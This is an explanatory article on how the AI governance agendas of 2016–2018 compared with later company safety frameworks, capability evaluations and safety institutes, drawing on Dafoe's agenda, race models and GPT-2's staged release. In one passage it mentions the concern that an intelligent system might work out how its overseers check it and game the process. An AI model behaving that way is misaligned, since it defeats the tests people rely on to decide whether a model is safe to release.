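# Why early AI governance research did not foresee the central role of company safety frameworks and model evaluations

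## The early agendas and the instruments they are compared with

AI governance is the study of how societies can steer the development and use of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, institutions, agreements and norms. The field took shape between 2016 and 2018, when a small group of researchers, many of them at or close to the University of Oxford, wrote its first research agendas. They gave most weight to rivalry between great powers, state control of AI and international agreements. After 2023, however, policy on the most capable AI systems came to rely largely on safety rules that companies wrote for themselves, tests of models for dangerous abilities by companies and new government institutes, and voluntary pledges collected by governments. How much of this the early researchers foresaw depended partly on who they were, what they were trying to do and what AI looked like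 when they wrote.

### A small field around Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), its turn towards AI began with a book about existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. (Sandberg worked at the institute and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.) FHI's researchers first concentrated on the technical problem of making AI safe, but they came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, since somebody would still have to make sure developers used it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which became the Centre for the Governance of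 AI, or GovAI. That team left the university in 2021 to become independent, and FHI closed in April 2024.

Few people worked on long-term AI policy at the time. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI reported five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, who together produced a little over ten pieces of work that year, including a study of China's AI strategy, a survey of machine-learning researchers and a syllabus on AI and international security. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which first appeared in 2017, Miles Brundage, then a researcher at FHI, gave what he called a nearly comprehensive list of places doing serious work on long-term AI policy. Its eight entries were GovAI, a pair of centres at Cambridge, three think tanks, and three AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI). He estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy dealt with highly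 capable future systems. A larger and faster-growing body of work concerned nearer-term issues such as driverless cars and drones.

These researchers knew the companies at first hand. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. It followed a workshop in Oxford in 2017. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, and others came from FHI, FHI's sister centre at Cambridge, Washington think tanks and a digital-rights group. Another was at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that was becoming FHI's most important funder. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

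Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), the fullest of the early agendas, addressed scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritised extreme risks. It mentioned in particular the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Dafoe and his colleagues did speak to officials, and he appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, but they had little immediate advice for regulators. Jade Leung, a researcher on the team, acknowledged to Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, that the group did not yet have sufficiently robust and concrete near-term recommendations, given how uncertain the whole problem was. In a podcast interview that Creighton quotes, Dafoe described the work as figuring out which problems were the most important and tractable. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review,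 still found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

### What AI could do then

The AI of those years was impressive but narrow. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The following year a new version beat the original 100–0. The first annual report of the AI Index (2017), which tracks progress in the field, lists similar feats. The error rate of image-labelling systems on a standard test fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2016, compared with about 5% for people. A system trained on 129,450 medical images could classify skin cancers about as well as 21 dermatologists. A poker program called Libratus beat four top players over 120,000 games.

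Each of these was a separate system, and its performance could collapse if someone altered the task even slightly. The AI Index gives the example of a person who reads Chinese, who will probably understand spoken Chinese too and may well know what to order in a Chinese restaurant. In 2017 engineers would have needed a different system for each of these tasks. Chatbots fell far short of human conversation, and no system had the common sense of a five-year-old. Brundage and his co-authors judged that AI did well on only a relatively small portion of the tasks people can do.

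The later tests presuppose a single model that can discuss almost anything. In 2017, nobody could ask one system to find a flaw in a bank's software and then to explain how to grow a pathogen. The early writers knew that more general systems might come, perhaps soon. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median expert put the chance of AI outperforming people at every task at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two decades, though he cautioned that the respondents had no known record of accurate forecasting.

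### Four instruments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a policy by November 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Their central device is the capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company might commit not to release it without tighter controls on its use and better protection against theft.

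Testers find out whether a model has reached that level by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could do, or help with, something that causes severe harm. In a simple version, testers ask the model questions about producing a pathogen, and biologists judge whether the answers would be useful in practice. A dangerous model can look harmless if testers make little effort, so they practice elicitation, which means trying to draw out the most the model can do with better prompts, added tools or further training.

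An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways of testing them. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also hosted the secretariat for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a survey of what scientists know about the risks.

Lastly, a voluntary commitment is a public pledge by companies, often arranged by a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. For example, a company may promise to put a hidden mark in the images its models generate so that others can recognise them as artificial. Companies have kept such promises unevenly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which firms did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it.

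In practice the four fit together as a sequence. A company pledges to adopt a safety framework. Before it releases a new model, its own staff test what the model can do, and a government institute may test it as well. The company compares the results with its threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, or if nobody can rule that out, the company adds safeguards, delays the release or withholds the model. Something close to this happened in 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their pre-deployment tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon, and all three reported adding stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. None of these steps needs a law, although governments have since made parts of the sequence compulsory. In its original form, the sequence is largely self-governance, because the company sets the rules,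 applies them and can change them.

### Why an agenda is not a forecast

A research agenda cannot be checked against later events the way a forecast can, because it does not predict a specific outcome or give a probability. Dafoe told readers not to expect strong advice on which work to prioritise, and he warned that topics outside his expertise might get less room than they deserved. The number of pages he gave a topic is therefore a poor guide to what he expected to happen.

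An omission from an agenda is even harder to interpret. Dafoe told researchers to favour questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and he thought a question was more likely to be neglected if it did not contribute directly and exclusively to somebody's profit or power. A writer following that advice might leave out the testing of commercial models because he had never thought of it, or because he assumed that companies, which have products to sell and reputations to protect, would work on it anyway.

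Agendas are also hard to judge as predictions because the people who write them hope to change what happens. If researchers warn of an arms race and governments then avoid one, the warning was not a mistake. The field also helped to bring about some of what came later. In its report for 2024, GovAI lists leading companies' voluntary frameworks among the initiatives that had drawn on its researchers' work and expertise. GovAI can hardly have overlooked frameworks it helped to build, though it may have come to the idea late.

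The agendas can still be criticized. Dafoe described his as an attempt to be comprehensive in "posing questions that could be pivotal", though he conceded in the same preface that it was nowhere near comprehensive in detail. By that standard, it is fair to fault his agenda for omitting a pivotal question, but not for leaving a well-posed one unanswered.

### Three grades of foresight and two claims

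Three grades of foresight describe these documents more precisely than "predicted" or "missed": a writer could raise a question, give it priority, or describe the mechanism. One of the examples Wiblin (2017) used to introduce the field, in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, was who would decide when a smarter-than-human AI system was safe to deploy. A single line like this is enough to raise the question of who controls release. To give that question priority, a writer would have to place it ahead of others, build a substantial part of the agenda around it, or urge researchers and funders to begin there. To describe the mechanism, a writer would have to set out something recognisable as the later practice, in which a company measures a named capability before release, compares the result with a published threshold, and holds the model back if the result is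 too high.

Some cases will be borderline. For example, Brundage asked whether it would be useful for AI developers to agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment and when one would be legitimate. This partly describes a threshold, but it leaves open who would measure the risk and how. The grades also don't always rise together, since a writer can describe a mechanism quite precisely in a passing sentence without ever suggesting that anybody should work on it.

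Two claims about the early agendas need testing in this way: that they expected states or militaries to lead the development of advanced AI, and that they overlooked governance by companies and through tests. The claims are often made together, but either could be true without the other. For example, a researcher might well have expected companies to build the technology and governments to control it.

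The early sources cast some doubt on the claim about states. Wiblin did ask in his introduction whether the world's top militaries would use AI for strategic advantage, and whether preventing an arms race would take a treaty. But according to the description of a 2018 talk by Leung, quoted by Creighton, private firms were the only prominent actors with stated ambitions to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's). Brundage thought companies and non-profits would probably remain the key drivers of progress, at least in the near future. Dafoe opens with a scenario in which a leading AI lab is on the brink of a breakthrough, and raises the possibility of leadership shifting to governments only later. If the claim holds at all, it probably holds for a later stage, after governments had grasped what the technology could do.

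The claim that early AI governance research missed the central role of company safety frameworks and model evaluations depends on what "missed" means. It is a serious criticism if nobody asked how AI companies would govern themselves, but a much milder one if people asked and nobody described the thresholds and tests.

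## What the agendas of 2016 to 2018 said about states, companies and testing

Much of the evidence on both claims comes from one document, Dafoe's *AI Governance*, which he first drafted in July 2017 and released as version 1.0 in August 2018. Arms races, treaties and the history of nuclear weapons dominate its discussion of politics, but it also contains scattered remarks on self-governance and testing. These remarks are easy to miss in 53 dense pages, most of which Dafoe told readers they might want to skim.

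### Three clusters of research

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters, which he compared to the work of building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, how quickly they might improve and what it would cost to make them safe, just as city planners need to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers the competing aims of companies, governments, researchers and the public, who correspond to the city's developers, businesses and residents. AI ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe admitted that this last cluster was the least developed, both in his document and among people working on AI governance.

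Within AI politics, Dafoe covered domestic politics, the world economy and international security, and he introduced security with the words "Potentially most importantly", partly because of the scale of the possible harm. In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he gave the example of submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Countries rely on them to strike back after an attack, but better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors might reveal where most of the submarines are, which would make the world much less stable.

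He also wrote that research on trade and industry was most relevant to scenarios in which AI did not yet give a military advantage. After that, security would probably dominate economic considerations, or at least heavily shape them. *Governing the AI Revolution* (Dafoe 2018), the abstract of a talk at Stanford, likewise singled out an international arms race as the conflict that researchers should learn how to overcome.

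The agenda's pages on the economy discuss companies at length. A firm with good AI attracts customers, the customers supply data, and the data makes the AI better. If this continued, Dafoe warned, a few firms could capture most of the value from AI services worldwide. He worried that this would increase inequality and that governments would respond by building up national champions, as they once did with oil companies and aircraft makers. He said little in these pages about how such firms would decide whether their products were safe.

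### When the state might take over

Dafoe's discussion of state control starts from how AI research worked in 2018. Researchers did most basic work in the open because they wanted recognition and believed in scientific openness. Companies kept some work partly closed, but according to Dafoe this tended to be the application of existing techniques rather than general AI research.

If the most advanced general research is public, a company's internal rules have little effect on who gets the technology or how carefully they use it. The question is then who might close the research, and the state is an obvious candidate. The later safety frameworks presuppose instead that a company trains a general model in private, and that outsiders learn what it can do only if the company tests it or lets someone else do so. Dafoe did say that the openness of 2018 could plausibly change, perhaps if people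 came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic military or economic asset. He also asked whether firms were keeping AI innovations as trade secrets, but his concern there was market competition.

He then turned to securitisation, which means treating a technology as a matter of national security, with the secrecy and state control that tend to follow. Dafoe asked how likely governments were to securitise AI research before anyone had built a transformative system, and when the state would get involved and when it should. He also asked which legal tools the state could use against AI companies and how the companies could respond. He gave no probability and left these questions to other researchers. They make sense only if companies are already doing the research when the government gets involved.

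The same is true of his strongest statement on the subject. He wrote that the mere perception that AI had great military or economic potential could lead to a radical break with the existing order, "shifting AI leadership to governments" and starting a massively funded race. This wording implies that someone other than governments was leading at the time.

Dafoe also saw a possible argument for secrecy. If a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leader arguably ought to stop its methods from spreading. In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) favoured openness for now but wanted to prepare for a later stage in which "trusted leading groups" would coordinate or even pool their research and could withhold their science and algorithms. These groups could be companies, government projects or both.

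### From a standards agency to a monopoly

Dafoe described four models of an international agency that might help countries end a race if one began. The models differ in how much power the agency would take from governments.

The weakest international institution Dafoe described is a safety agency that sets and administers standards. He considered it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because countries cannot tell whether a rival is complying with an agreement until they all know what counts as compliance. A more powerful agency would also check for violations and rule on them, and could then authorise states to impose sanctions. Dafoe compared this version to the World Trade Organization and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A still more powerful agency could enforce cooperation itself. The most powerful is what he called the Atomic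 Development Authority model, in which a global body outside the control of the great powers would develop the most dangerous AI and hold a monopoly on it.

The name comes from the American plans of 1946 for international control of nuclear energy, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan that followed it. Many of the Oxford researchers read up on this episode. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the world had almost had strong global governance of a powerful technology, and he largely blamed Stalin for the failure. He also explained why AI would be harder to control this way. The American planners could identify steps in nuclear production that a country would take only if it was considering a bomb, so an authority would know which sites to watch. AI has no such steps, since a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. This seems an especially serious problem for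 the monopoly model, because an authority that controlled every system with a dangerous use might have to control much of the ordinary economy.

Dafoe was cautious about the prospects for cooperation. He listed six conditions that make an agreement between countries more likely and thought that AI compared badly with other technologies on four of them: whether the parties agree on what compliance means, how easily they can verify it, how much they would lose if the other side cheated, and how tempting cheating is. But he also thought that the risks of an unrestricted race might give everyone a strong interest in a deal, and that relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

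Dafoe presented all four models as ways for countries to avoid an arms race. The standards agency most resembles the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023, but he gave it only a few lines and did not describe it as testing anything.

### Companies and tests in the same agenda

In Dafoe's opening scenario, a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could probably achieve superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capabilities will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe asked which deployment plans would be most likely to turn out well for the world, and what advice researchers could give to AI labs, governments, NGOs and the public. He defined the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario, along with AI's other high-stakes implications.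 His choice of scenario makes it unlikely that he expected a military project to reach such capabilities first.

Dafoe's clearest reference to self-governance by companies is two sentences in footnote 101, which he attached to a passage about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and political influence campaigns. He proposed studying how private companies had come to govern themselves across borders, and why such efforts had succeeded or failed. He thought this particularly relevant because several AI companies had already introduced measures of their own. The only source he gave was a reading list by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on industry self-regulation.

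He discussed testing mostly in connection with the "safety production function", a term adapted from economics for the relation between what developers put in and how much safety they get out. His list of inputs includes money, talent, computing power, limits on what a system can do, and "evaluation time". He did not claim to know how much of each a developer would need. On an optimistic view, preventing a catastrophe would cost 1–10% of the cost of developing the system, on a middling view 10–100%, and on a pessimistic view more than 100%.

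Much would also depend on the developers' motives. Dafoe described one view that companies would learn to build safe systems after a few accidents led to lawsuits, regulation or consumer pressure. A more pessimistic view was that profit, power and overconfidence would outweigh safety, most likely if reckless development caused no small accidents to serve as a warning. This disagreement is close to the later argument about whether companies can govern themselves, although Dafoe presented it as a matter of how hard the technical problem is.

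He asked several other questions that would later matter for governance by testing, including how far outsiders could observe that an AI system was safe, as external oversight would require, and whether inspectors could verify some properties of a system without learning a company's technical secrets. He also listed whistleblower protections among the arrangements that might be useful, but did not elaborate. He knew that tests could fail, having taken from earlier AI safety research the insight that human overseers might not recognise problems in a complex system, and that an intelligent system might work out how its overseers were checking it and game the process.

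In a talk in Boston in 2017, Dafoe came closer to describing the testing of models before release. He thought it plausible that getting an advanced AI system to act on human values might not be very hard, as long as developers had enough time to test the finished system. He compared this to testing a drug before giving it to the population. Without enough time, such testing would be almost impossible. He concluded that researchers should ask whether developers would have the time and incentives to test, and then turned directly to the problem of preventing a race. He did not discuss who should run the tests or what result should stop a release. *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of undated slides by Dafoe with the same title as his Stanford talk, lists medical trials as a case study for AI governance, next to the Baruch Plan and the physics laboratory CERN.

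The agenda's most exact material on measuring AI is in an appendix and concerns forecasting. Dafoe wanted indicators that would show researchers when an important capability, such as carrying out powerful cyberattacks, was near. An indicator *Y* should be present if the event that matters, *E*, is near and absent if it is not, so that P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) are both close to 1. He warned against indicators that developers could reach by some trick, and he wanted each one specified clearly enough that judges would not have to ask later what it meant.

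A good capability threshold has to meet the same requirements, but some of what Dafoe asked for makes sense only in forecasting. He wanted AI to have a fair chance of reaching each indicator soon, ideally close to 50%, because forecasters learn most from predictions that could go either way. But a company may well need a threshold that its next model has only a 1% chance of crossing. Dafoe also asked for accuracy in both directions, whereas for a company deciding whether to release a model, missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Most importantly, he did not tie his indicators to any action. If a system met one, forecasters would revise their expectations and the developer could carry on as before.

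### A race between unnamed teams

Dafoe referred readers to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) for a formal account of how a race could damage safety. The paper models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

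The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has a capability of 0.7, the follower has 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.1. The follower can beat this with any safety level below 0.4, which would give it an almost 40% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the follower, so it cuts its precautions and moves ahead, and the leader has to cut its own in reply.

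The teams stop cutting safety once the leader's safety level falls to 0.4. To win at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which would give it at most a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower, so it gains nothing by taking more risk. The leader wins the race, and there is a 60% chance that its AI causes a disaster. In general, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

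Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk over all possible capabilities, and they compared races in which teams know each other's capabilities with races in which nobody knows even their own. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
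| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, as one might expect. Armstrong and his co-authors were more surprised by the effect of information. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing takes a moderate risk. The paper therefore advises teams to build trust, share discoveries or merge, and researchers to prefer technical approaches in which taking risks gains a developer little time.

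The racers in this model could be companies as well as countries. The paper refers to "teams" throughout and mentions nations only once, in a remark about building trust "between nations and groups". Two hostile governments would probably have high enmity, while two companies might have less, particularly if the loser could still make money from the winner's technology. But the companies could also be closer in capability, which would push the risk back up. The model therefore fits the competition between AI companies after 2023 at least as well as a contest between America and China.

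The model leaves out most of what would now count as governance. No customer, regulator or tester checks the winning system before use, and the developer alone decides how safe it will be. Such a check is easy to add to the example above. Suppose no team may use a system with a safety level below 0.5. The leader can then raise its level to just under 0.7, because the follower could beat it only by going below the minimum, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%. A mandatory test before release could have this effect if it really measured safety, and so could a promise that both teams kept. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams might agree to move away from the dangerous outcome, but did not say what such an agreement would contain.

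### Other texts of the period

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016, revised 2018) considers what governments and others should want from policy if machines far more intelligent than people are on the way. It assumes that they are, without arguing for it, and looks at how this should change people's existing priorities, whatever those are. For example, someone who cares a little about economic equality today and someone who cares a lot might both have reason to care more in a world where machines do almost all the work.

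Their paper describes a race between "developers" who might abandon caution to be first, but it does not specify whether these are firms or states. They used "governance" to mean the actions of states and also norms and arrangements that come from AI companies, investors and NGOs. The abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, lists the same four groups as the actors for whom the conclusions are relevant. But to prevent a global catastrophe, they considered much stronger measures, such as central control over a dangerous technology or a monitoring system that could detect and stop anyone trying to use it for destruction.

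In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that most AI companies at the time were American and that their main rivals came from China, which had kept foreign firms out and cultivated its own. He called it hyperbole to speak of an arms race between companies such as Google and Facebook. He considered an arms race between countries a real possibility, though, and warned that careless talk might lead to one, since each side need only believe that the other was racing. He was worried about the attention given to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which Putin had made while commenting on students' science projects.

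Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made that warning the subject of a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. They discussed both companies that competed for researchers and countries, such as China, that had announced national ambitions. They argued that describing all this as a race could encourage people to cut corners, but they did not forecast who would win one.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and their co-authors mainly discuss people misusing AI that others had developed. As questions for further research, they ask whether developers should assess the risks of their work before publishing it, and whether they could keep a system private while giving customers access through a central service. Leading AI companies later did both, so this is one of the better examples of early foresight about company practice, although the report presents these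 measures as options to explore.

Writers on military affairs paid more attention to the state. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in a 2017 report on AI and national security, advised the American government on how to keep its technological lead while limiting the risk of catastrophe. Michael Horowitz, in a 2018 article on the balance of power, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and thought that its military effects would depend partly on whether commercial or military research led the way. Both texts are mainly about what armed forces might do with AI, and a reader could easily mistake that for a view about who would invent it.

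*Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot, 2018) is a 19-page syllabus compiled after a two-week course at Yale on arms control and arms races. It covers bargaining between states, deterrence, inspections and the history of nuclear treaties. Zwetsloot acknowledged that domestic politics and industrial policy were somewhat absent. Industry does appear in economic studies of competition between firms and in one chapter on the prospects for self-regulation in research with both peaceful and harmful uses. Zwetsloot also wrote that scientists and industry were likely to play a central role in any effort at restraint in AI. But a student who read the whole list would have learned far more about missile treaties than about how a company decides that a product is safe.

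### Who they expected to build advanced AI

Dafoe described companies as the leading AI developers at the time, and he imagined a breakthrough happening in a lab. His statements about states taking over AI development are nearly all conditions ("if general AI becomes regarded as a critical military (or economic) asset") or questions about how probable a takeover was. The usual reading of these texts, as forecasts that states or militaries would lead the development of advanced AI, is therefore mostly wrong.

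Dafoe did make one fairly plain prediction in his Boston talk. He said the "site for governance today" was the Partnership on AI, a private-sector organisation that had recently admitted NGOs, including his own institute. He thought it might plausibly guide AI well in the near term and could grow in importance later, but that governments were likely to get more involved at some point. He was predicting who would govern AI, rather than who would build it, and he expected companies to come first and governments second.

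Dafoe seems to have taken a state takeover seriously and wanted researchers to prepare for it. He thought it plausible that AI would have transformative military consequences in the near or medium term and that national security could become the dominant perspective. His work on international politics dealt mostly with races between countries and ways to stop them. Defenders of the usual reading could add that academics often write "could" when they mean "probably will". But this is not enough to conclude that he expected a takeover, especially since he had warned readers not to treat his agenda as advice about what to prioritise.

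AI governance researchers in this period generally assumed that the hardest problems of control would arise between governments, even if companies built the technology. This assumption helps explain why Dafoe worked out four models of an international agency and left company self-governance in a footnote. It also affected how he treated testing. He discussed evaluation time as an input to technical safety, capability indicators as an aid to forecasting, and outside observation as a requirement for agreements and oversight. He kept these separate in 2018, whereas a company safety framework combines them in one procedure and adds a decision about release.

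## Company rules and a turn towards laboratories, 2016 to 2022

Companies had begun to write rules for themselves before Dafoe finished his agenda. Five companies set up a joint forum for good practice in 2016. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing under certain conditions, and in 2019 it held back a language model because people might misuse it. From 2019, several researchers asked how AI companies could make their promises believable and who might check them.

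### A forum and a charter

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, on 28 September 2016. Its aims included improving public understanding of AI and working out best practices for the industry (Parloff 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). The founders said in a joint statement that for the moment they would not use it to lobby governments (eWeek, *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*). Six board members from non-profit organisations joined in 2017. The partnership later had more than 50 member organisations, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

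Many of the companies that later made voluntary commitments belonged to the Partnership, but its stated purposes did not include inspecting products. Members were free to ignore its recommendations.

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, made a more specific promise in its Charter of April 2018, four months before Dafoe released his agenda. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

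The promise makes sense in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader whose only rival drops out no longer has a reason to cut its precautions. Like a capability threshold, it ties an action to a condition. But the condition is a forecast of another project's chances of success, which no test in 2018 could have settled. OpenAI would also have had to decide whether the other project shared its values, and a company in a close race can always find reasons to doubt that.

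OpenAI continued to cite the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which listed it among the features of the company's structure that were supposed to align its incentives with a good outcome. But nobody outside the company could enforce it. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles had dropped the clause, although the old Charter was still on the company's website in June.

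### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI also said in the Charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. It quoted this line ten months later, on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, which introduced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject within a few tries, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

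OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. So it withheld the training code, the dataset, and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave researchers a much smaller version. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

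In May it adopted the term "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original stance. OpenAI would now publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each before moving on. (It at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them.)

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
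|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model might help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Risk of misuse well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and more than five groups had replicated the model |
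| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

Between stages, OpenAI assessed how easily different users could get coherent text from each version, how much human help this took, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It also looked for signs of misuse and weighed them against the demand for beneficial uses. Four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, agreed to study both the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. OpenAI said in August that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that plan.

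The partners' results were mixed. The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda by doing so themselves for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a working system might need 99.9% or more. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

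OpenAI published the full model anyway. Its text scored 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the model. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, which had scored 6.07. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could approve many small increases in risk without ever assessing the total.

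In a blog post criticizing the decision to withhold GPT-2, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the model was an ordinary step in work many groups were doing and that the alarm was out of proportion. Others complained that academics could not check the results without the model. The delay also had a limited effect, because in August two young computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

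Still, OpenAI had some influence on its competitors. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, took similar approaches with their own language models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but describes how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

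GPT-2 is an early case of a company making release depend on an assessment of misuse. OpenAI restricted the model, let outsiders study it before release, and said that their findings could stop the next step. The main omission was a threshold. OpenAI never said beforehand what credibility score or amount of misuse would have made it hold back the full model, so nobody could show that it had broken its own rule. The harms were also much milder than those in later safety frameworks, since the worst OpenAI expected from GPT-2 was convincing lies on a large scale.

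### Why companies might cooperate

Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI by the time of the GPT-2 release. He and two colleagues there wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), one of the first detailed studies of safety as a problem between companies. They argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like.

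Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each earn 4 if both develop AI carefully and 1 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and its rival earns 5. Let *p* be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will be careful. That company can then expect to earn 4*p* by being careful and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, by cutting corners. The second amount is always larger, so both companies cut corners and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had been careful.

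Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the reward for cutting corners alone from 5 to 3. Cutting corners is then worth only 2*p* + 1, and a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Askell and her co-authors identified five things that make cooperation more likely, each of which changes a number in this example: more trust, a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a company that cuts corners alone, and a worse result when everyone cuts corners.

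Askell and her co-authors considered outside influences that the race model of 2013 left out. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't usually compete by making their medicines more dangerous. Askell and her co-authors thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies selling them. They also compared two cases of self-regulation in the United States. The nuclear industry's scheme for inspecting power stations generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back up the nuclear scheme with sanctions.

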